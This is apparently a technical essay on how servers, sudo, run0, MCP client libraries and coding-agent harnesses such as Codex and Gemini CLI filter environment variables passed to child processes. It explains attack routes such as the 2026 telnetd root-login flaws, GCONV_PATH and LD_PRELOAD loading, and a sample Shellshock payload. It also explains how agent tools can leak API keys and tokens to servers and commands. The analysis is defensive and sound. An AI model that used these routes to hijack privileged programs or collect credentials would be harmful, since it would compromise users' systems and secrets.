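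### The flaws of early 2026

On 19 January 2026 Kyu Neushwaistein reported that a client could log in to an InetUtils telnet server as root without a password. According to the GNU InetUtils advisory, telnetd put the client's `USER` value on the command line of `login` without checking it, and `login` could treat a carefully chosen value as an option that skips the password check. The bug, CVE-2026-24061, was introduced in a commit of 19 March 2015, almost eleven years earlier. The maintainers had a patch the day after the report. They chose to sanitise every value that telnetd inserts into that command line, because others, such as the name of the remote machine, might cause the same problem.

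An allowlist of names would not have prevented this, because the danger came from what telnetd did with the value of `USER`. NetKit's list includes `USER`, and so did the list that a developer proposed for InetUtils a few weeks later.

Ron Ben Yizhak of the security company SafeBreach then studied the repaired program and on 5 February reported another way past the password, using the variable `CREDENTIALS_DIRECTORY`. Systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on most Linux systems, sets this variable to the directory holding a service's credentials. Since release 2.40 of the util-linux package, `login` has also looked in that directory, and a file there can make it skip authentication. Because telnetd let the client set the variable, someone with an ordinary account could point `login` at their own directory and become root.

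`CREDENTIALS_DIRECTORY` did not exist in 1995, so nobody could have put it on a denylist then. It became dangerous to telnetd when a different package's developers added a feature to `login`, a kind of change Wheeler had said no programmer could foresee. The InetUtils maintainers responded by making telnetd delete that one variable before starting `login`, which brought their denylist to five entries.

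It proved insufficient in less than three weeks. Justin Swartz, a developer, wondered whether the 1995 flaw had come back, and on 24 February *Telnetd Vulnerability Report* (Swartz, 2026) confirmed that in effect it had. The original loader variables no longer worked, but a client could still send `GCONV_PATH`, which tells glibc where to find its character-conversion modules. `login` prints its prompt in the local language, and a client could set other variables so that the prompt needed converting. glibc then loaded the attacker's module into a root process. As in 1995, the attacker needed a file on the machine but no password.

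`GCONV_PATH` is on glibc's list of variables to delete, but as Swartz pointed out, glibc does not apply the list when telnetd, running as root, runs `login` as root. If an administrator had forced AT_SECURE on, as Hartman's setgid trick would do on Linux today, glibc would have deleted `GCONV_PATH` but not `USER` or `CREDENTIALS_DIRECTORY`.

### Which variables to accept

Swartz concluded that telnetd had to stop using a denylist, and Solar Designer agreed. In the first version of Swartz's patch, telnetd kept only `PATH` and `TERM` from its inherited environment and accepted `USER`, `LOGNAME`, `TERM`, `LANG` and names beginning with `LC_` from the client. Swartz admitted that he had "cargo-culted" the language variables from OpenSSH, meaning that he had copied them without working out whether they were needed.

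Solar Designer objected to the first half because the variables telnetd inherits come from inetd, which the administrator controls, and may be there for a reason. His example was an `LD_PRELOAD` setting that loads a hardened memory allocator into every network service. Attackers had used the same variable in 1995, but here it is a defence because the administrator sets it. Swartz agreed, and in the third version of his patch telnetd left inetd's variables alone and filtered only the client's. It also dropped any client value that contained a slash or was just `.` or `..`, the names for the current directory and its parent.

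Those tests are meant for values that point to files. They would have let through the `USER` value behind the January flaw, because it needed no slash. A test on values has to fit how the receiving program will use them, and `login` used this one as a command-line argument.

A telnet client can also send its terminal type through a separate part of the protocol. Swartz noticed that a bad `TERM` value could bypass the filter that way and applied the same check there.

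The maintainers adopted a stricter patch by Collin Funk, which Debian (2026) shipped on 30 March. telnetd now empties its environment before it communicates with the client and ignores every variable the client sends, except those the administrator has named with the new `--accept-env` option. The change reached the main version of InetUtils in release 2.8 on 29 April, according to the notes forwarded by Coopersmith (2026) in *inetutils-2.8 released with 2 CVE fixes*.

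| Server | Variables it accepts from a client | Tests on values |
|---|---|---|
| InetUtils telnetd, before 2026 | All except `LD_*`, `_RLD_*`, `LIBPATH` and `IFS` | None |
| NetKit telnetd | `TERM`, `DISPLAY`, `USER`, `LOGNAME`, `POSIXLY_CORRECT` | None |
| Solar Designer's 2001 version | The same five | No slash; under 256 characters |
| NetBSD telnetd | Ten names, including `TERM`, `DISPLAY`, `EDITOR` and `PAGER` | `TERMCAP` may not begin with a slash |
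| Swartz's proposal | `USER`, `LOGNAME`, `TERM`, `LANG`, `LC_*` | No slash; not `.` or `..` |
| InetUtils telnetd 2.8 | None, unless the administrator names them | None |

With its default settings, telnetd 2.8 accepts no environment variables, as was the case with Borman's faulty patch of 19 October 1995. Few people still depend on telnet to carry their language settings, so the default probably causes few problems. The patch also discards inetd's variables along with the client's, so `login` won't load an allocator that the administrator preloads through inetd's environment. If the administrator accepts a variable, telnetd passes its value to `login` without checking it.

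Telnet can also leak variables from the client to the server. A server can request the value of an environment variable, and a client without proper checks will send it. This flaw was catalogued in some telnet clients in 2005 as CVE-2005-0488. Solar Designer suggested checking the InetUtils client, and Swartz found that it revealed variables the user had never chosen to export. According to Debian's patch notes, InetUtils had never received the fix. A developer who connected to a hostile server could therefore have exposed `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY` or any other variable the server requested. InetUtils 2.8 sends only variables that the user has marked for export, which is an allowlist that protects confidentiality.

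### OpenSSH's AcceptEnv

The `--accept-env` option is modeled on the `AcceptEnv` setting in OpenSSH, the usual SSH server on Linux. The administrator adds a line such as `AcceptEnv LANG LC_*` to the server's configuration, and the server copies matching variables from the client into the session. Without such a line, it accepts only `TERM`, and only when the client asks for a terminal. Debian's packaged configuration adds `LANG` and `LC_*`, which is why many people mistake them for OpenSSH's own defaults.

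Under `SendEnv`, users list the variables the client may send, and the server accepts only those that it also lists. The server cannot request variables the way a telnet server can.

OpenSSH also handles the variables at a safer point. telnetd wrote them into its own environment and then started a root program that had not yet authenticated the user. OpenSSH authenticates the user first, keeps the accepted variables separate from its own, and gives them to a process that runs as that user. Someone with a normal account therefore cannot use a hostile variable to do more than they could by typing a command.

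The remaining risk involves restricted accounts, such as the `nologin` accounts that Wheeler's correspondent broke into through a `.ssh/environment` file. OpenSSH now ignores that file unless the administrator turns on `PermitUserEnvironment`. The OpenSSH manual warns administrators about `AcceptEnv` for the same reason. An `AcceptEnv` pattern such as `LC_*` also lets in any variable with that prefix, even one unrelated to language.

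### sudo's change of default

sudo lets an administrator give a user permission to run some or all commands as root. It is itself setuid root, so glibc removes its listed variables before sudo's code begins. But sudo takes on root's identity fully before it starts the command, so glibc does not clean the environment a second time.

Early versions of sudo dealt with this by deleting variables known to be dangerous. On 3 July 2007, sudo's maintainer announced in *sudo 1.6.9 rc1 is now available* (Miller, 2007) that "the environment is no longer preserved by default." Commands would instead get a small new environment with a few of the user's variables copied in. *Regarding SUDO behaviour change with environment variable handling in RedHat 5* (Miller, 2010) reports that the setting that does this, `env_reset`, already existed and that several Linux vendors had turned it on before it became sudo's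 default.

Karel Zak proposed turning on `env_reset` in Fedora with a list of 32 variables to keep. In a February 2006 thread that includes Bressers (2006), *sudo env_reset in FC5*, the discussion turned to whether the list should include variables that give the path of an executable, such as `EDITOR` and `LESSOPEN`. An allowlist keeps out variables that nobody considered, but someone must still judge the others one at a time.

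The reason for the change is in sudo's manual. According to Arch Linux's *SUDOERS(5)*, an administrator should leave `env_reset` on because it is "not possible to block all potentially dangerous environment variables." (An older edition, Debian's *SUDOERS(5)*, has "blacklist" in place of "block.")

Sudo still uses the old denylist when `env_reset` is turned off. In Apple's published copy of sudo's source code, which is from an older release, the list is much broader than glibc's and covers variables for Python, Perl, Ruby, Java and several shells. The entry for `PERLIO_DEBUG`, which makes Perl write a debugging file, never matches the real variable because the entry has a stray space at the end.

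### How env_reset builds an environment

With `env_reset` on, sudo does roughly the following:

1. It creates an empty environment.
2. It goes through the user's variables one by one. If a name is on the `env_check` list, sudo copies the variable only if its value passes a test. If the name is on the `env_keep` list, sudo copies it without that test. It leaves out everything else.
3. It sets `HOME`, `MAIL`, `SHELL`, `LOGNAME` and `USER` to suit the target user, normally root, and supplies default values for `PATH` and `TERM` if the user's did not survive.
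4. It adds variables such as `SUDO_USER` and `SUDO_COMMAND`, which record who ran what.

Apple's copy has seven entries in `env_check`: `TERM`, `COLORTERM`, `TZ` and four for languages, including `LANG` and `LC_*`. The usual test rejects any value that contains a slash or a percent sign. A slash could turn a language name into a file path. An attacker could use a percent sign to exploit a badly written program that passes the value to C's `printf`, which treats percent signs as instructions.

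`TZ`, which sets the time zone, needs its own test because legitimate values such as `Europe/Paris` can contain a slash. sudo rejects a `TZ` value that is an absolute path outside the system's time-zone directory, uses `..` to move up a directory, contains spaces or unprintable characters, or exceeds the system's maximum path length. The number of checks needed for this one variable illustrates why sudo tested a handful of values and dropped the rest. Miller recalled that before version 1.6.9, `env_check` had no effect when `env_reset` was on.

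The ten names on the `env_keep` list include `DISPLAY`, `HOSTNAME`, `LS_COLORS` and `PATH`. Sudo also drops any variable, whatever its name, if its value begins with `()`, unless the administrator has written a rule that matches both the name and the value. Bash can store functions, which are executable code, in the environment in this form.

`PATH` is on the list despite what Bishop did with it, so sudo by itself would pass a hostile `PATH` to a root command. The `secure_path` setting prevents this by replacing the user's `PATH` with a fixed one. It is off in sudo's built-in defaults, so the protection depends on the configuration file. Debian has set `secure_path` there since 2011, and the Sudo project now does so in its own default file.

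sudo resets `HOME`, and its manual strongly discourages adding it to `env_keep`. If sudo kept the user's `HOME`, someone allowed to run only one harmless command as root could point that command at their own configuration file and end up running anything as root.

The manual makes the same distinction Solar Designer made for inetd. An administrator can name two files of extra variables. sudo treats the first, `env_file`, as part of its security policy and adds its contents unfiltered. It filters the second, `restricted_env_file`, as if the user had typed it. Both files use the same format, and sudo treats them differently only because the administrator trusts their writers to different degrees.

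Users can keep their environment by running sudo with the `-E` option, if the administrator has allowed it. Users who may run every command are allowed to do this by default. It gives them little extra power, since they can already run anything as root. `env_reset` matters most for users who may run only a few commands. It also protects fully trusted users from variables they have forgotten or never knew about, unless they use `-E`.

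sudo-rs, a newer version of sudo written in the language Rust, removes one of these choices. According to Debian's *sudoers.5.man*, an administrator cannot disable `env_reset` there, and sudo-rs always drops values that begin with `()`. The administrator can still add names to `env_keep`. So it is possible to make the allowlist longer, but not to go back to a denylist.

### The sample environment under sudo

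The table shows what a root command receives when a developer runs it through sudo with the twelve sample variables. It uses the lists in Apple's copy and assumes ordinary values such as `xterm-256color` and `en_US.UTF-8`.

| Variable | `env_reset` on | `env_reset` off |
|---|---|---|
| `PATH` | Replaced if `secure_path` is on, otherwise kept | The same |
| `HOME` | Replaced with root's | Kept, unless another setting resets it |
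| `TERM`, `LANG` | Kept after the test on values | Kept after the test on values |
| `LD_PRELOAD` | Gone before sudo starts | Gone before sudo starts |
| `PYTHONPATH` | Dropped | Dropped, by name |
| `GIT_SSH_COMMAND`, `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` | Dropped | Kept |
| `SSH_AUTH_SOCK`, `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY`, `GITHUB_TOKEN`, `DATABASE_URL` | Dropped | Kept |

With `env_reset` on, eight of the twelve variables disappear. With it off, two do. glibc alone removes one.

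sudo's authors wanted to stop users from controlling root's programs. They had no particular reason to hide the caller's passwords from root, who can read the caller's files anyway. Yet `env_reset` removes all four credential variables, simply because nobody put them on the list. A denylist written for one danger does nothing about another. An allowlist can help with both, and it can drop `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` even though sudo's authors adopted the rule many years before anyone had a use for that variable.

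An allowlist that leaves out `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` prevents `sudo git push` from reaching the developer's ssh-agent. An administrator can add the variable to `env_keep` for a single command, without passing it to other programs the user runs through sudo.

### Starting from a fresh process

sudo's command is still a descendant of the user's shell, so the environment is only one of the things sudo has to clean. It also closes stray open files and deals with the umask and resource limits. For some of these it depends on the rest of the system. According to the manual, where the system has no way to set limits for each user, the command keeps most of the caller's. Every kind of inherited state that a future kernel adds will need a decision of its own.

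The systemd project's alternative, run0, avoids the inheritance. It appeared in systemd 256 in 2024. A user types `run0` and a command, much as with sudo, but run0 is not setuid and never becomes root. It works in these steps:

1. run0 sends a request to the service manager, the root process that started when the machine booted.
2. A separate service, polkit, decides whether the user may do this and usually asks for a password.
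3. The service manager starts the command as a new service, with itself as the parent.
4. run0 connects the user's terminal to a new one that belongs to the command, and passes text between them.

Because the command does not descend from the user's shell, it cannot inherit the shell's variables, open files or limits. It starts with the environment that the service manager gives to services, which the administrator sets. Solar Designer wanted something similar from telnetd, which would keep the settings from its trusted parent process and discard those from the remote client.

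run0 passes on only the variables it sends explicitly. It sends `TERM`, so that programs can draw on the user's screen, and the user can add others by name with `--setenv`. With the sample environment, a root command started by run0 would get the developer's value of `TERM` but none of the other eleven values. Its `PATH` and `HOME` would come from the system.

This approach needs a running service manager, which many containers lack, and it moves trust from one setuid program to the service manager and polkit. Both must handle requests from untrusted users correctly, and a flaw in either could be as serious as a flaw in sudo. However, neither has to start in an environment that an attacker prepared.

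run0 also keeps one part of the user's surroundings. When the target user is root, the command starts in the directory where the user typed it, unless the user specifies another. A program that reads settings from its current directory will read whatever is there, just as it would under sudo.

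## Allowlists in the Model Context Protocol libraries

By default, the official TypeScript library for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives a local MCP server only six environment variables. According to a comment in the library's source code, sudo's allowlist inspired this one. sudo's allowlist protects a root command from the user who runs it, while the library's mainly has to keep the harness's secrets from the server.

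### Starting a local server

A harness can connect to an MCP server over the network or start one on the developer's machine. A remote server inherits nothing from the harness because it is not the harness's child process. For a local server, the Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specifies that the client, the part of the harness that implements the protocol, launches the server as a subprocess. The client then writes requests to the server's standard input and reads replies from its standard output, one message per line.

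The developer's settings supply the command, which is often `npx`. `npx` downloads a JavaScript package if necessary and runs it, so a single line of settings can start code the developer has never read. glibc strips nothing in such a launch, so a plain fork and exec would give the server all twelve variables in the sample environment.

### Six names

A copy of the TypeScript source file in Codebase MCP, a third-party project, shows the list for Unix systems: `HOME`, `LOGNAME`, `PATH`, `SHELL`, `TERM` and `USER`. Unless the harness specifies an environment, the library builds one like this:

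1. It creates an empty environment.
2. It looks up the first name on the list in the harness's own environment. If the variable is not set, it moves on to the next name.
3. If the value begins with `()`, it skips the variable.
4. Otherwise it copies the name and value unchanged.
5. After the last name, it starts the server with the new environment, without going through a shell.

Unlike sudo, which loops over the caller's variables, the library loops over its own list of names, so it never reads `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY`. This is simpler, but the list can't include patterns such as `LC_*`.

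The six names are almost the same as those sudo ensures every command has. But sudo resets most of them to suit the target user, while the library copies the developer's values because the server runs as the developer. A hostile `PATH` therefore reaches the server unchanged.

The library passes `PATH`, `HOME` and `TERM` and drops the other nine sample variables, including all four that hold credentials or give access to them. One of those nine is `LANG`, and without it a server may fall back to basic language settings and mishandle accented letters.

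The filter applies only to environment variables. The server still runs under the developer's user ID and can read credential files under `HOME`. It also starts in the harness's working directory, usually the project directory, unless the harness sets a different one.

### The guard against shell functions

The check for `()` exists because of a bash feature that lets users export a function to other copies of bash started from the same shell. Until 2014, bash stored the function's code in an environment variable named after the function, with a value that began with `() {`. When a new bash started, it treated any variable with such a value as a function definition.

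Bash also had a serious bug, known as Shellshock, in the code that read these definitions. The code ran any commands that followed the end of the function. If `TERM` contained `() { :; }; echo hello`, starting bash would run `echo hello`. The attack worked with any variable name, so a list of safe names could not prevent it, and a filter had to check the values.

Patched versions of bash accept functions only from variables whose names begin with `BASH_FUNC_`, and the library's list leaves those out anyway. The library's check for functions therefore matters only if the machine has a very old bash and one of the six permitted variables contains a function. A hostile caller of sudo could arrange that, but a harness normally gets these values from the developer's own shell, so the check probably stops very few attacks, though it takes almost no effort to keep.

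### Adding a variable for one server

A server that works with GitHub needs a GitHub token, which the default list removes. Developers usually supply it through an `env` block in that server's settings. In an example from the documentation of Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, the block sets `GITHUB_PERSONAL_ACCESS_TOKEN` to `$GITHUB_PERSONAL_ACCESS_TOKEN`. Gemini CLI replaces the second name with the value from the developer's shell, so the token does not have to be in the settings file, and other servers do not receive it.

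The Python library uses the same selection loop and then adds the extra variables to the defaults, according to the code in the Model Context Protocol's *stdio*, a page of the library's reference manual. A server given one extra token therefore gets both the token and the default variables. If an extra variable has the same name as a default, its value replaces the default value.

In Codebase MCP's copy of the TypeScript file, an explicit environment replaces the defaults. If a harness passes only the token, the server starts without `PATH` or `HOME`. To avoid this, the harness's programmers must call `getDefaultEnvironment` and add the token to the result. The Model Context Protocol's *client/stdio*, a reference page for the beta of version 2, still says the defaults apply if the harness does not specify an environment.

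Neither library filters what the harness adds, so an `env` block can set `LD_PRELOAD` as well as a token. Gemini CLI's documentation describes an explicit entry as the user's "informed consent" to share that variable with that server. This is reasonable if the developer wrote the entry, but less so if it came from a configuration file in a stranger's project.

A Go package documented on pkg.go.dev has to be stricter, because the program it launches can extend the allowlist by declaring which variables it needs. The package passes `HOME`, `PATH`, `TMPDIR` and a few groups of names, plus any variables the program declares that aren't on a denylist. This prevents a malicious program from getting a secret on the denylist just by declaring it.

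### Inheriting everything by default

Unlike the other two libraries, the C# library lets a local server inherit all of the harness's variables unless the programmer sets `InheritEnvironmentVariables` to false, according to *Transports*, a page of the Model Context Protocol's C# documentation. A harness that relies on the C# defaults therefore passes all twelve sample variables, while the TypeScript library would pass three.

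Turning inheritance off gives the server an empty environment, without even a `PATH`. The programmer then has to add the variables the server needs, usually by calling `GetDefaultEnvironmentVariables`. On Unix this function returns the same six variables and applies the same check for `()`. The Model Context Protocol project added both options in a code change that also turned inheritance off in two of the library's sample programs and included a test that the default set never contains `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY` or `GITHUB_TOKEN`.

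The documentation warns that inheritance can expose such credentials to untrusted servers, but also that some servers will fail without inheritance. It suggests adding variables such as `JAVA_HOME`, proxy settings or `LD_LIBRARY_PATH` where a server needs them. glibc removes `LD_LIBRARY_PATH` from the environment of setuid programs. Setting it here is much less dangerous, because the developer supplies the value for a program running as the developer, but the example shows that the environment a server needs can be far from minimal.

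Microsoft's *Announcing v2.0 of the official MCP C# SDK* (2026) says that stable code written for version 1 will keep working. Making an allowlist the default could break existing harnesses, which is probably why the project made it optional. However, developers who have never thought about the environment need the protection most and are unlikely to find the option.

Even a programmer who means to use an allowlist can leave inheritance on by accident. In May 2025, OpenAI gave its coding agent Codex an allowlist of eleven environment variables to pass to MCP servers on Unix. According to the commit message for *feat: update McpClient::new_stdio_client() to accept an env*, developers often have API keys in their environment, and a server should get those keys only if the user has configured it to. The programmer, who had found the protocol's documentation incomplete, checked what Anthropic's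 Claude Desktop app passed to a server and added language, terminal, time-zone and temporary-directory settings.

But the code in that commit passed the list to a Rust function that adds variables to the inherited environment, without first clearing that environment. A server would have received the "safe" variables along with all the others. The commit's test checked only that the new list contained `PATH` and that an explicit value for `USER` took effect. To catch the mistake, the test would have had to start a child process and look for a variable that should be missing, as two of the C# library's tests do.

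### Redaction in Gemini CLI

Gemini CLI starts servers with the TypeScript library's code but passes it an environment built from the harness's full set of variables, so the six-name default has no effect. Gemini CLI instead relies on redaction, a denylist that removes variables whose names suggest secrets.

In January 2026, *Fix unintended credential exposure to MCP Servers* (Adib234, 2026) made redaction compulsory for local MCP servers. It added three Google credential variables, including `GEMINI_API_KEY`, to the list that Gemini CLI must never pass, and made the CLI warn users when they added a local server.

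Extensions, add-on packages that can bring their own servers and settings, were harder to handle. An automated reviewer first flagged that an extension's secret settings could bypass redaction. A revision blocked those settings, and the reviewer then flagged that this would break extensions that needed them. The final version let extensions pass their own settings to their own servers, and the project merged it on 28 January.

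Two weeks later, *Revert unintended credentials exposure* (Adib234, 2026), by the same contributor, removed the protection despite its title and made redaction optional again. The project released the reversal in version 0.28.2. The contributor gave no reason, but it may have been that the January version also filtered the variables in a server's `env` block, according to the automated review of the reversal. That would have stripped tokens that users had deliberately provided.

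By November 2026, Gemini CLI's documentation again described redaction as the default, this time with an exemption for variables in the `env` block. It lists the patterns `*TOKEN*`, `*SECRET*`, `*PASSWORD*`, `*KEY*`, `*AUTH*` and `*CREDENTIAL*`. In the sample environment, these match `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY`, `GITHUB_TOKEN` and `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` but not `DATABASE_URL`, so Gemini CLI needs another rule to catch a password there. Read literally, `*AUTH*` also matches the harmless `GIT_AUTHOR_NAME`.

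The patterns were written to protect confidential data and do not match `LD_PRELOAD`, `PYTHONPATH` or `GIT_SSH_COMMAND`. In September 2026, the release notes for Gemini CLI 0.60.0 described a separate measure that sanitises "runtime-altering environment variables" for extensions and tools.

Gemini CLI also has a strict mode for GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs, that drops every variable not on an allowlist. The list at first lacked `TERM` and `COLORTERM`, so text editors could fail to start. *fix(core): whitelist TERM and COLORTERM in environment sanitization* (deadsmash07, 2026), which the project accepted in March 2026, added both. Ordinary redaction had never removed these variables because their names did not look like the names of secrets.

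### How allowlists widen

The missing `TERM` was easy to fix, since the variable only describes the terminal. Windows needed a similar addition, `PATHEXT`, which lists the file endings that mark a program, such as `.cmd`. *Add PATHEXT to default STDIO env vars in windows* (timesler, 2025) added it to the Python library's defaults. OpenAI's *fix(windows-path): preserve PATH order; include core env vars* also expanded Codex's Windows list, so that common tools would work without their own `env` blocks.

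A more drastic fix is to give up the allowlist. The coding assistant Continue passed little more than `PATH` to its MCP servers, and `npx` failed for a developer who managed Node.js versions with asdf. fbricon (2025) proposed passing the whole environment, seeing no reason to leave out the other variables by default. fbricon also mentioned a smaller fix, adding `HOME` and perhaps a couple of other variables. That would have kept the credentials out, but someone would have had to work out which variables were missing.

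deepseek-tui, a terminal agent for DeepSeek's models, has two allowlists. The narrower one is for shell commands, and the wider one is for MCP servers, because common ways of starting a server with `npx`, `uvx` or Python had failed. (`uvx` downloads and runs Python packages, much as `npx` does for JavaScript.) A comment in the code justifies the difference on the grounds that users configure these servers themselves, whereas the agent chooses its own shell commands.

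Bernstein's *Environment variable isolation* describes another broad list, for coding agents instead of MCP servers. Bernstein launches and coordinates these agents. Each agent gets the variables on the base list plus the API keys for its own model provider, and Bernstein has no setting to turn the filter off.

The main additions, compared with the six-name list, let the following back in:

| Variables | Where they pass | What they let back in |
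|---|---|---|
| `PYTHONPATH` | Both | Python modules from any directory in the value, ahead of the standard library |
| `NODE_OPTIONS` | deepseek-tui's MCP list | Options for Node.js, including one that loads a chosen file before the program's own code, much as `LD_PRELOAD` does |
| `NPM_CONFIG_*`, `UV_*` | deepseek-tui's MCP list | The site from which `npx` or `uvx` downloads packages, and any credentials stored under these prefixes |
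| `HTTPS_PROXY` and similar | Both deepseek-tui lists | A machine that relays the server's traffic, sometimes with a password in its address |
| `SSL_CERT_FILE` and similar | deepseek-tui's MCP list | A choice of which certificates to trust, and so of who can pose as a secure website |
| `GIT_SSH_COMMAND` | Bernstein | A command that Git runs when it connects to a remote repository over SSH |
| `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` | Bernstein | The ability to log in as the developer with any key in ssh-agent |
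| `OPENAI_BASE_URL` | Bernstein, for agents such as Codex | The address that receives the agent's model requests, with the same danger as `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` |

deepseek-tui's MCP list passes five of the twelve sample variables: `PATH`, `HOME`, `TERM`, `LANG` and `PYTHONPATH`. Bernstein's passes these five plus `GIT_SSH_COMMAND` and `SSH_AUTH_SOCK`. Both still drop `LD_PRELOAD`, `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY`, `GITHUB_TOKEN` and `DATABASE_URL`.

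Most of the variables deepseek-tui adds to the allowlist affect integrity. An attacker can exploit `PYTHONPATH` or `NODE_OPTIONS` only after getting a hostile value into the harness's environment, and a developer's own value is usually harmless. Letting these variables through seems acceptable because some servers may not start without them.

The two prefixes are more of a problem. `UV_*` matches `UV_PUBLISH_TOKEN`, which lets its holder publish Python packages in the developer's name, despite a comment in the code that secrets won't be exported silently. The tests check that variables such as `GITHUB_TOKEN` are excluded, but they include no secrets that begin with either prefix. The user configured the server, but that gives little protection because the user may not have read its code, and the next download may contain different code.

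Bernstein passes `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` to agents, which is riskier still because even the developer's ordinary value is dangerous. Its documentation describes a coding agent as a way for arbitrary code to run in the developer's environment and recommends keeping secrets away from it. Yet even the generic agent type, which gets no API keys, can reach ssh-agent. Bernstein already adds API keys by agent type, and it could add `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` the same way, only for the types that need to push code.

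## Codex's policy for the commands an agent runs

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs shell commands that the model requests. Its `shell_environment_policy` setting controls which environment variables those commands receive. At first, the policy passed only variables on an allowlist. In August 2025, OpenAI changed the default to pass everything except variables with secret-looking names, and by September 2026 its documentation listed that exclusion as off by default. If a developer hasn't changed the setting, Codex therefore passes all twelve sample variables to any command the model requests.

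### Why Codex has a policy

Early versions of Codex passed their own environment to every command. For a developer who pays through an API key, that environment can include `OPENAI_API_KEY`, which Codex needs to reach the model. A test script or package installer doesn't need the key but could read it. OpenAI decided this was a poor default and added the policy in 2025. According to the commit message, running `printenv OPENAI_API_KEY` in Codex's sandbox printed the key before the change and nothing after it.

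The policy was written for shell commands, while MCP servers have the separate list described in the previous section. A good list is harder to write for commands. An MCP server usually does one job, and its instructions name the token it needs. A shell command may compile a program, run a calculation on a graphics card or deploy a website, and each can depend on variables that only the developer knows about.

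### The five steps

According to the comments in OpenAI's code, Codex builds the environment for a command in this order:

1. It takes a starting set according to `inherit`. With `all`, this is a copy of Codex's own environment. With `core`, it is a short list of basic variables, and with `none` it is empty.
2. If `ignore_default_excludes` is false, it removes every variable whose name contains KEY, SECRET or TOKEN, in capitals or small letters.
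3. It removes variables that match a pattern in `exclude`, such as `AWS_*`.
4. It adds the names and values in `set`, replacing any that are already there.
5. If `include_only` contains any patterns, it removes every variable that matches none of them.

The setting in step 2 is a double negative, so setting it to `true` turns the filter off. The policy can be configured as a denylist (`all` with some exclusions) or an allowlist (`core`, `none`, or `all` with `include_only`).

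In the published order, `set` comes after the name filter, so a developer can use it to supply `GITHUB_TOKEN` even when the filter is on. But `include_only` comes last and can remove what `set` added. An example in OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* starts from `none`, sets `PATH` and `MY_FLAG`, and then includes only `PATH` and `HOME`. If Codex follows the published order, the command receives only `PATH`, because the last step removes `MY_FLAG` and `HOME` was never added.

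It is also easy to expect `include_only` to fetch variables, when it can only remove them. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy*, gives a recipe for passing a token to a tool for Sentry, an error-tracking service. It starts from `core`, turns the name filter off and lists `SENTRY_AUTH_TOKEN` under `include_only`. By OpenAI's order the token never arrives, because `core` did not copy it in the first place. OpenAI's advice for such cases is to start from `all`:

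```toml
[shell_environment_policy]
inherit = "all"
ignore_default_excludes = true
include_only = ["PATH", "HOME", "LANG", "SENTRY_AUTH_TOKEN"]
```

This is a true allowlist, since the last step drops every name that isn't listed, but broad patterns weaken it. The *exec env.rs* page on docs.rs shows a copy of the code from a project derived from Codex. One of its tests uses the pattern `*PATH` to keep `PATH` and drop `FOO`. That pattern would also keep `PYTHONPATH` and `LD_LIBRARY_PATH`.

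### From core to all

OpenAI soon dropped the allowlist as the default, changing `inherit` from `core` to `all` on 7 August 2025. In the commit message, it described the old default as "too clever" and added that users can control the environment without this setting by choosing which variables they give Codex when they start it.

That alternative doesn't solve the problem the policy was written for. If Codex takes its API key from the environment, starting it without the key hides the key from Codex as well as from the commands. Only the harness can keep the key while withholding it from the commands it runs. The complaint about cleverness is easier to accept, because when a command works in the terminal but fails under the agent, the developer is likely to suspect the code or the model long before thinking of a missing variable.

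The August change left the name filter on. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* still gave it as on by default in May 2026. By September, OpenAI's *示例配置*, the Chinese edition of the same page, gave these defaults:

| Field | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `inherit` | `all` | Commands start with everything Codex has |
| `ignore_default_excludes` | `true` | The filter on KEY, SECRET and TOKEN is off |
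| `set` | Empty | Codex adds nothing on the developer's behalf |
| `filters` | No active entries | No further names are removed or required |
| `experimental_use_profile` | `false` | Codex does not run commands through the user's shell profile |

The `filters` table is a newer way to write the exclusions and inclusions, with each pattern marked "exclude" or "include." The order of the steps is unchanged. OpenAI now calls the separate `exclude` and `include_only` lists legacy settings and advises against using them with `filters` in the same configuration layer.

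The page doesn't explain the name filter's new default. OpenAI may have changed the program, or it may have corrected a page that was already wrong. Either way, some developers probably think they have protection they lack. *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot* (Vaughan, 2026) described the filter as automatic as late as July. Explicitly setting `ignore_default_excludes = false` turns the filter on under either default.

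### Three months without loader variables

For a few months, Codex also had a rule much closer to setuid stripping. It began as an option, `CODEX_SECURE_MODE=1`, which removed the variables that control the dynamic loader. On macOS, according to OpenAI's code, the option also stopped debuggers from attaching to Codex and disabled core dumps, the files that hold a crashed program's memory. From version 0.43.0, released on 1 October 2025, ordinary copies of Codex automatically deleted every variable beginning with `LD_` or its macOS equivalent, `DYLD_`.

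Some developers need those variables. Software for graphics cards and fast arithmetic is often installed in unusual directories, and programs find it through `LD_LIBRARY_PATH`. Without that variable, a program may load a slower library or run the work on the CPU, with no error message. Fitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine* reports that a matrix calculation took about 2.71 seconds with the stripping and 0.239 seconds without it, a factor of eleven. It also reports slowdowns of 100 to 300 times for work on graphics cards, but describes that work only in general terms. OpenAI's release notes confirm slowdowns of more than ten times.

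OpenAI's fix, which Fitch dates to 9 January 2026, removed the whole routine from the command-line program. OpenAI had added the routine as a precaution rather than in response to a known security problem. It kept the routine in a separate proxy program that relays requests to the model, where nobody's calculations depend on the loader variables.

The affected programs in this case kept running and gave the right answers, but slowly, and it took more than three months for someone to trace the cause. This complicates the usual argument that people quickly notice when a filter removes too much. Fitch suggests a debugging command that prints the environment a command actually receives. A harness could also list the names of the variables it has removed, without their values. Either would make a strict default much easier to work with.

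The stripping added little security to offset this problem. It ran before Codex's main function but after the dynamic loader had acted on `LD_PRELOAD`, so any hostile library was already loaded into Codex. It could protect only the programs Codex started afterwards, which were the ones that needed the variables. OpenAI has considered a version that removes the variables for Codex itself but still passes them to commands. That version would also act too late to stop `LD_PRELOAD` if it ran at the same point.

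### The sample environment

The table shows what a command receives under three versions of the policy, with no other settings.

| Variable | `all`, name filter off | `all`, name filter on | `core` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `PATH`, `HOME` | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| `TERM`, `LANG` | Kept | Kept | Uncertain |
| `LD_PRELOAD`, `PYTHONPATH`, `GIT_SSH_COMMAND` | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
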